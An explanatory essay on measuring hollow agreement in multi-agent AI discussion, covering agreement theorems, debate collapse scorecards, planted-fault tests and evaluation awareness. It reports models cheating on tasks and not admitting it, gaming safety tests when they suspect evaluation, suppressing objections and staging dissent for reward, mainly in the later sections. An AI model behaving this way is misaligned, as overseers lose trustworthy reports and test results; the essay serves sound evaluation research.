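Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a theorem about two people with the same prior beliefs, meaning the probabilities they would give before seeing any evidence. If each person's current probability for an event is common knowledge between them, the two probabilities must be equal, even if they are based on quite different evidence. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on. Two people who tell each other their probabilities and trust each other meet this condition.

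Aumann's example is a coin of unknown bias, with every possible bias equally likely at the start. Two people each toss it once in private. The one who sees heads gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and the one who sees tails gives it 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. But what someone saw can't always be worked out from the figure, because a person who got three heads in four tosses would also say 2/3.

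*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that two such people will reach agreement if they keep exchanging and revising their probabilities, provided that each could have observed only a finite number of things. They may repeat the same conflicting figures for many rounds first. Each repetition can rule out something the other person might have seen, even though an observer would see a deadlock. But the probability they settle on may differ from the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence.

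*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives a simple example. Two agents each see one random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and have to estimate the probability that the bits differ. Each agent says 50% whichever bit it sees, because the other bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. They agree at once, and further rounds don't help because their answers reveal nothing about their bits. If they had told each other their bits, both would have known the answer for certain.

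Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. Suppose each bit has a 51% chance of being 1. An agent that sees 1 now says 49% and an agent that sees 0 says 51%, so each agent can work out the other's bit. They can do this only if they state exact probabilities and know how to decode them. If they round to the nearest 10%, both say 50% again and neither learns the other's bit. The same happens if they just say "it could go either way".

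Two people who hold the same opinion may also have seen the same evidence or different evidence. A later review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* describes a coin that lands either heads 90% of the time or tails 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice, and two people each see one of the flips without knowing which one the other saw. If both see heads, both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. Hearing that the other person is also 90% sure raises this to about 94%, because they may have seen different flips. They can then tell each other which flip they saw. If the flips were different, they become about 99% sure, and if they saw the same one, they return to 90%. Two agents that each report being 90% sure might likewise have read the same web page.

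Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement implies accuracy when the agents' information is substitutable, meaning each agent's information is worth less to someone who already has the other's. Readings from two thermometers in the same room are usually substitutable. The two bits are the opposite, because either bit is useless alone and decisive with the other. The private facts in a hidden profile also matter mainly in combination.

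All these results assume that the agents are trying to reason well. Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two agents that ignored their evidence and both said 1/2 would agree before exchanging a message. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies further assumptions in Aumann's proof, such as common knowledge that both people update their beliefs in the standard way. Language models may not meet these assumptions.

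### Private answers before and after discussion

One test is to ask each agent privately for its answer before and after the discussion. Agreement is hollow if an agent endorses the group's answer in public but afterwards gives a different one in private.

Some mismatches will be due to chance, because a language model does not always give the same answer twice. If an agent picks one of two answers 90% of the time, two private answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) even without pressure from others. The tester should therefore ask several times and compare the results with those of agents that had no discussion.

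Like a secret ballot, this test cannot detect a sincere mistake that the whole group shares.

### Counting changes of mind

If the questions have known answers, the tester can also check whether discussion improved or worsened the group's answers. Suppose a group answers 100 questions by majority vote and gets 60 right before discussion. If discussion then corrects 8 wrong answers but turns 15 right ones wrong, the group ends with 53 right.

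| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

The group goes from being unanimous on 40% of questions to 95%. A harmony reward for unanimity would more than double, even though the group gets seven more questions wrong. The group changed 25% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 20% of its wrong answers.

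The errors have also become harder to notice. The group is unanimous on 95 questions and right on 53, so it is unanimously wrong on at least 42. Before the discussion, it was unanimous on only 40 questions in total. A split vote gives users a reason to check the answer, and the discussion has removed almost all split votes.

The fall in accuracy could still be due to chance. If discussion were equally likely to spoil an answer or correct one, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 8 would occur about 21% of the time. At the same rates, 400 questions would produce 60 spoiled answers and 32 corrected ones, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A tester needs several hundred questions to detect a difference of this size reliably.

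### Collapse and correction in AI debates

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) applied this kind of scorecard to debates among three copies of the same model. Each debate covered one multiple-choice question and lasted three rounds. The paper calls a change from a right majority to a wrong one a collapse, and a change from a wrong majority to a right one a correction.

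Comparing total scores before and after a debate can hide its effects. In one set of 200 questions, a group of GLM-4.6 agents had 152 right before the debate and 151 afterwards, but the debate had turned six right answers wrong and corrected five wrong ones. The number of changed answers is also a poor guide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers about equally often, but Llama groups lost 8.5% of their right majorities and Sonnet groups only 2.2%.

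Across 6,925 debates on difficult questions from many subjects, the researchers recorded 253 collapses, 59% of which began in the first round. They used saved debates to test two possible rules. One always keeps the first vote and ignores the debate, and the other does so only when the majority changes early.

| Rule | Debates | Collapses prevented | Corrections lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
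| Always keep the first vote | 6,525 | 251 | 804 | −553 |
| Keep the first vote if the majority changes in round one | 1,255 | 74 | 56 | +18 |

Always keeping the first vote would have lowered accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points. Doing so would be worthwhile only if spoiling a right answer were at least 3.2 times as bad as failing to correct a wrong one. That might be true if the first answer is the safe one, such as leaving a working system alone. The second rule did better, but the researchers tested it on different debates, which included several models especially prone to collapse. Among the other models, it prevented no collapses and lost seven corrections.

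These results are more favourable to debate than Bertalanič and Fortuna's, in which agents that reviewed only their own answers did at least as well as agents that debated. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison in 12 settings and found that private review was 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points less accurate than debate. Much of the gap arose because private review left more ties unresolved. When the researchers gave ties the credit expected from a random choice, private review ranged from 1.6 points less accurate than debate to 0.4 points more accurate. So discussion helped these groups partly by resolving ties.

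A scorecard also needs a separate row for groups that start without a majority. On 1,324 hard mathematics problems, groups of one Llama-based reasoning model lost a correct majority on 72 and corrected a wrong one on only 22, yet their accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.4%. They had started without a majority on another 207 problems, and ended up getting at least 91 of those right.

Reasoning reduced both collapses and corrections but eliminated neither. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to medium cut collapses from 43 to 33 and corrections from 78 to 49 on the same 2,000 questions. The reasoning experiment covered open models with up to 32 billion parameters, so today's strongest models may have quite different rates. The method also needs an answer key, which a tester won't have for most business decisions.

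### Separating opinion from evidence

An agent can be right to change its mind but do so for a poor reason. To find out whether it responds to its partner's opinion or to the evidence, a tester can save a discussion and rerun it with a different stated opinion from the partner and the same evidence. The reverse test keeps the opinion and changes the evidence.

| | Partner recommends A | Partner recommends B |
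|---|---|---|
| Evidence favours A | Agent chooses A 90% of the time | Agent chooses A 30% of the time |
| Evidence favours B | Agent chooses A 70% of the time | Agent chooses A 10% of the time |

Changing the partner's opinion moves the agent by 60 percentage points, while changing the evidence moves it by only 20. The agent's agreement with the partner is therefore mostly hollow, even when the partner is right.

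Li and colleagues ran a partial version of this test before their debates. They gave each model a counterargument to its answer, sometimes by itself and sometimes credited to two other agents. They also varied the argument's strength. Crediting the argument to other agents made 21 of the 22 models more likely, on average, to change their answers on 188 questions that all the models answered.

That extra sensitivity to other agents did not predict which models would collapse in a debate. How often a model changed its answer overall was a much better predictor (correlation 0.89 across seven model families). The accuracy of the group's first vote predicted collapse almost as well (−0.82) and requires no extra testing. This suggests that many collapses came more from a general readiness to change answers, or from not knowing the answer well, than from deference to a majority.

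Following another's opinion can be reasonable. In Aumann's theorem, each person treats the other's opinion as a sign of evidence they haven't seen, which can justify very large changes of mind. Aaronson gives the example of Bob, who puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice, who puts it at 90%. If they are ideal reasoners with the same prior beliefs, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to average 90%. The opinion-swap test is therefore fair only if the agent already has all its partner's evidence and knows that it does. Edited discussions can also look odd, because a partner that lists five reasons for A and then recommends B seems confused or dishonest.

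### Planted faults and private facts

The tester can also plant a fault in a piece of work, or give one agent a private fact that decides the question, and see whether the fault or fact affects the outcome. Agreement is hollow if the group approves the faulty work or settles the question without the fact. The two-bit puzzle works well as a small version of this test. Agents that share their bits can solve every puzzle, while agents that share only their probabilities have to guess and are right about half the time.

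A test is more useful if it records where the fault or fact gets lost. Suppose that in 100 trials an agent notices the fault 80 times, mentions it 50 times and persuades the group to fix it 20 times. The agent notices the fault but stays silent in 30 trials, and the group ignores its warning in another 30. Better tools for finding faults would address only the 20 trials in which the agent doesn't notice the fault. In Paliskara and colleagues' group orders, by contrast, agents usually sent the important request, but the agent placing the order often hadn't read it.

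A team can pass a test that contains only faulty work by objecting to everything, so the tester should mix in work without faults. A team that flags 18 of 20 faulty items but also 16 of 20 sound ones has shown little ability to tell them apart. Small tests can also make a team look better than it is. A team that misses 14% of faults still has about a 5% chance of catching all 20 faults in a test.

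Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. A tester who changes a plus sign to a minus sign knows exactly what is wrong, whereas a real fault might come from two modules that work separately but fail together. Faults that caused trouble in past projects before anyone found them are probably a better choice.

### Asking again once the pressure is gone

An agent may have agreed because of a deadline, an insistent user or a reward for settling. The tester can remove that pressure and ask the agent again, much as Pruitt and colleagues telephoned the Buffalo participants months after mediation. The agreement looks hollow if the agent returns to its original position without new evidence.

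An agent in a fresh session may return to its original answer only because it no longer has the facts that changed its mind. The tester should therefore supply the evidence from the discussion but leave out who supported which answer. The tester should also avoid questions like "Are you sure?", which can themselves pressure an agent to change its answer. For comparison, the tester can ask the same question of agents that agreed from the start. If 10% of them change their answers, a rate of 12% among agents that yielded is weak evidence of hollow agreement.

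Asking an agent why it agreed is a less reliable test. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it tested for cheating on tasks attempted to cheat. It also reports that the models did not reliably admit this when asked and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. An agent that suppressed an objection might be just as unreliable when explaining why it agreed.

Removing the pressure in one conversation also doesn't remove a habit the agent learned in training. If a harmony reward has made an agent agreeable everywhere, the agent may give the same answer in private, months later, and to a neutral questioner. The test is therefore better at detecting temporary pressure than a lasting tendency to agree.

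### The best available deal

For a negotiation, the tester can compare the deal with the best result the two sides could have reached together. In the example with issues X and Y, an even split was worth 12 points in total and the trade was worth 20, so the split might seem to deserve a score of 60%. But the two users may have had other options. The score should measure how much of the possible gain they captured:

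score = (value of the deal − value without a deal) / (value of the best deal − value without a deal)

Suppose each user could have got 5 points elsewhere. The even split then scores (12 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 20%. If A yields on both issues, the total and the score are the same, but A's user gets nothing and would have been better off walking away. The tester therefore has to check each user's result as well as the total.

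Adding up points assumes that a point is worth the same to both users, which is hard to justify outside an experiment. It may be enough to check whether the agents missed a deal that both users would prefer. With ten terms and three options for each, there are 59,049 possible contracts, and a program can check them all in moments.

This test depends on knowing what the users want. Someone who gives a supplier generous terms to protect a long relationship will seem to have bargained badly if the tester counts only the price.

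### Costs to outsiders

A deal can be ideal for everyone who negotiated it and still harm people outside it. If 14 is the highest price that buyers will pay, the three colluding sellers from the earlier example earn the most profit they can, 120. They would score 100% on a comparison with the best joint outcome, even though the buyers have lost the same 120.

The tester should list the people outside the negotiation whom the agreement could affect, and estimate how they would have fared without it. If the agents are sellers, this means comparing their prices with competitive prices. If they review each other's work, it means counting the faults that reach users. The agreement is hollow if the agents gain by weakening the competition or checks that protected those people.

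An agreement can be healthy even when an outsider loses from it. A seller that offers a customer an honest discount takes business from its rivals, which is how competition is supposed to work. The comparison also depends on whom the tester remembers to include. Harms that arrive late, or that are spread thinly across thousands of people, are easy to miss. It helps to list the affected groups before seeing the deal, so that nobody can leave one out because the result would look bad.

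### Appointed and genuine dissenters

A developer who finds hollow agreement may want to assign one agent to object. Groups of people have long done this by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured plan. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. The other group members either did not know the devil's advocate's real opinion, knew that it matched the assigned position, or knew that it contradicted it. Real dissent led to better results on the quantity and quality of solutions than any of these arrangements, even the one in which the devil's advocate believed the assigned position.

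Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared sincere and assigned dissent using identical arguments, so any difference could not come from sincere dissenters arguing better. Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case with other members whose arguments were in fact pre-programmed. Some participants believed that the lone dissenter was sincere, and others believed that the experimenter had asked for the dissent. Nemeth and colleagues report that in an earlier comparison, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view.

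In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that someone who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking, but people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

Appointed dissent may still have some value. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complex planning task (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, another formal method, but took longer to make a plan. The study compared two kinds of organised dissent with each other, so it does not conflict with the findings on real dissent.

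The experiments with AI agents don't show whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. Yao and colleagues' "troublemaker" agents were instructed to disagree, and mixing them with peacemakers brought at most a small benefit. Kumarappan and Mujoo's scripted dissenter had a large effect on Llama, which had no way of knowing whether the argument was sincere. Researchers could test whether sincerity matters to a model by keeping the objection identical and changing only a line that says whether someone had assigned the agent to object.

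A compulsory objection carries less information than a voluntary one, even without any psychological effect. Suppose 20% of plans are faulty, and a reviewer who chooses when to object does so for 80% of the faulty plans and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 plans, it objects to 16 faulty ones and 8 sound ones, so an objection raises the chance of a fault from 20% to 67%. If the reviewer has to object to every plan, its objection leaves the chance at 20%. The group can then learn only from the reviewer's arguments, and has to work out for itself which ones are serious.

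It therefore seems better to assign an agent to look for faults and let it report when it finds none. Developers could also create genuine disagreement by giving agents different evidence or using models that tend to reach different answers. In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment, the students who disagreed before the discussion were defending their own preferences.

### Dissent performed for a score

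A developer who rewards objections can get hollow dissent in place of hollow agreement. An agent might raise a trivial concern, then withdraw it and thank its colleagues for their answers. The transcript would look like a careful debate even though the agents had examined nothing important.

A developer can test two teams on equal numbers of sound plans and plans with planted faults, which can help distinguish useful dissent from dissent put on for show.

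| Team | Objects to faulty plans | Objects to sound plans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| B | 60% | 5% | 55 points |

Team A objects far more often, so a reward that counts objections would favour it, even though team B's objections are much better evidence that something is wrong. The developer could also replay each discussion with the objection deleted. If team A's plans always turn out the same without its objections, those objections are probably for show. A single unchanged plan proves little, because a good group will sometimes consider an objection and correctly reject it.

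Agents could learn to satisfy these measures too. If every planted fault in training is an arithmetic error, an agent can earn a good score by checking only arithmetic. Similarly, an agent rewarded for giving the same answer in private and in public could earn the reward by repeating the group's answer in private. Developers should therefore keep some tests out of training and regularly change the kinds of faults they plant.

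### Models that suspect a test

All these tests are less informative if agents recognise them and behave differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from showing almost no awareness of tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

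A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily act differently. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 was treating its audits as tests. A judge model linked these signs to a concrete choice by the audited model in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

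Two other experiments changed what models knew about the test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. peralice calls the results very tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and this comparison used a single environment.

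In the OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but models did substantially better when told the correct objective of the test and substantially worse when told a wrong one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective incorrectly.

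The two findings may be compatible, because the line that affected Fable 5.2 mentioned behaviour and so gave a clue to what the benchmark measured. Both suggest that a tester should worry about what an agent thinks a test is for. An agent that believes a test measures teamwork might approve a faulty plan that it would question in a test of careful reviewing. The tester can run the same discussion twice, describing it once as a test of teamwork and once as a test of careful reviewing. If the agent catches 40% of planted faults under one description and 90% under the other, neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many it would catch at work.

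When an agent often suspects that it is being tested, it is harder to isolate how it behaves when it doesn't. Suppose an agent reports 95% of faults when it suspects a test and 70% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials, its overall score is 94%, but users would get only 70% if it never suspected a test in ordinary use. Only about eight of 200 trials would show how it behaves without suspicion, and an agent may also have suspicions that it doesn't mention.

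Evidence from real use avoids part of this problem. A company could take a random sample of plans that its agents approved, wait for faults to appear, and check whether any agent had seen the relevant evidence beforehand. This is slow, and it misses faults that nobody discovers. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly, which gives it some idea of how far to trust each test.
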